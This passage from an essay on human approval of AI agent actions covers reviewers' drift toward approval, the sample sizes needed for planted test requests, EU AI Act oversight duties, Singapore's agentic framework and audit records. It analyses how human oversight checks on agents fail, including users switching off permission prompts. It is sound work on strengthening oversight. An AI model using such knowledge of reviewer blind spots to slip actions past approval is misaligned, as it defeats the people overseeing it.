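Simpler remedies have mostly failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the prevalence effect, which suggests that greying out an "Approve" button for five seconds may not help. By contrast, the 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before the advice appeared, so people could form their own answer first. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also raised false alarms. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each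 scan.

### What would transfer to approval prompts

Reviewers of agent requests probably also drift towards the usual answer, because the drift comes from expecting a target to be rare. The details of visual search apply to them less well. A screener has to notice a shape, whereas a reviewer may read an email to the auditor and still not know that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. Planted requests to delete files would probably not prepare anyone for that, so the test cases would have to resemble the dangers the company worries about, including those that depend on a file's history.

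The number of test cases needed is also a problem. In the first of the letter experiments, planted screens raised the share of screens containing a target from 10% to 25%. A company with 5 dangerous requests per 1,000 would have to add about 330 fake dangerous requests for every 1,000 real requests to reach 25%. Nobody knows whether a much smaller number would change how reviewers behave.

Measuring how often reviewers catch bad requests takes fewer planted requests. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. A company could pool several reviewers' results to learn whether the queue works long before it could fairly judge one person. It should also plant legitimate requests that look suspicious, or it will reward people who refuse everything.

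Approving a planted test request must do no damage, as in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Test requests are easier to plant in a shared queue than in a personal assistant, because the assistant's owner knows what they asked for and may lose trust if it invents alarming requests.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every item whether they had been right. In a queue, confirming after each approval that the request was safe would mostly teach reviewers that requests are safe. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on the planted cases, especially the missed ones, because otherwise the reviewer doesn't know that a danger was there.

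### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

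These duties depend on a system's purpose, not on how independently it acts. The high-risk list includes many uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and the Act also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. A coding agent, an inbox assistant or the invoice agent generally wouldn't. The insurance agent that escalates repair bills wouldn't either, because the list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

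The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents directly. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which a person must approve, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions or when an agent behaves unusually, and that they regularly audit whether human oversight is effective. It is more specific about when to require approval than Article 14, which describes the abilities an overseer needs and leaves the choice of checkpoints largely to the provider and the user. Its call for audits also addresses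 a gap that Mitchell and colleagues see in governance rules generally, which list what overseers must be able to do but rarely cover whether they realistically can. An audit could test this with planted requests.

### Proof of a click and proof of judgement

An approval log shows that somebody approved a request. To show that the person could judge it, a company also needs evidence that they had the relevant information, enough knowledge and time to use it, and the power to refuse.

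| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, time and answer | Someone with access approved | Whether they read the request |
| The exact action and the evidence on the screen | The information was available | Whether they opened or understood it |
| A reason written before the approval | They produced an answer | Whether they copied it from last time |
| Refusals, and what the agent did next | The reviewer had the power to stop the agent | Whether they refused the right requests |
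| Results on planted good and bad requests | They can tell such cases apart | How they do on other kinds of danger |

The fourth record is easy to overlook. If a refusal never reaches the agent, as can happen with one type of UiPath task, the reviewer's care has no effect on what the agent does.

Good test results show that the process can catch such errors, which is much more than a signature shows. They don't prove that someone judged a *particular* request well. A company that can produce only reviewers' names and approval times has little basis for blaming the reviewer when something goes wrong.

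### The case against friction

Friction takes time. If a person answers 200 requests a day and each forced question takes 20 seconds, the questions alone take 67 minutes, most of it spent on requests that were fine. People will also learn to type "looks OK" when they have to give a reason, so the company will have a record that appears to prove they used judgement but doesn't prove it.

Users can also switch the prompts off. Many Claude Code users had already bypassed ordinary permission prompts, and more demanding ones could lead more users to do so. Suppose a forced question raises the catch rate from 40% to 55% among people who keep the prompts on. If more than 27% of the users who had prompts on switch them off in response, and nothing else reviews their agents' actions, the overall catch rate falls. A company can require employees to keep the prompts on, but they can still answer without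 thinking.

For frequent, low-risk actions, these objections are strong enough to favour a standing rule or, as Amazon prefers, a technical limit on what the agent can do. They are much weaker for a step that happens once in a run and can't be undone. In the invoice task, the software could ask the user one question before showing the request to send the email: "What is the auditor allowed to receive?" The user would answer "totals only", and the screen would then show that answer beside the history of report.csv.
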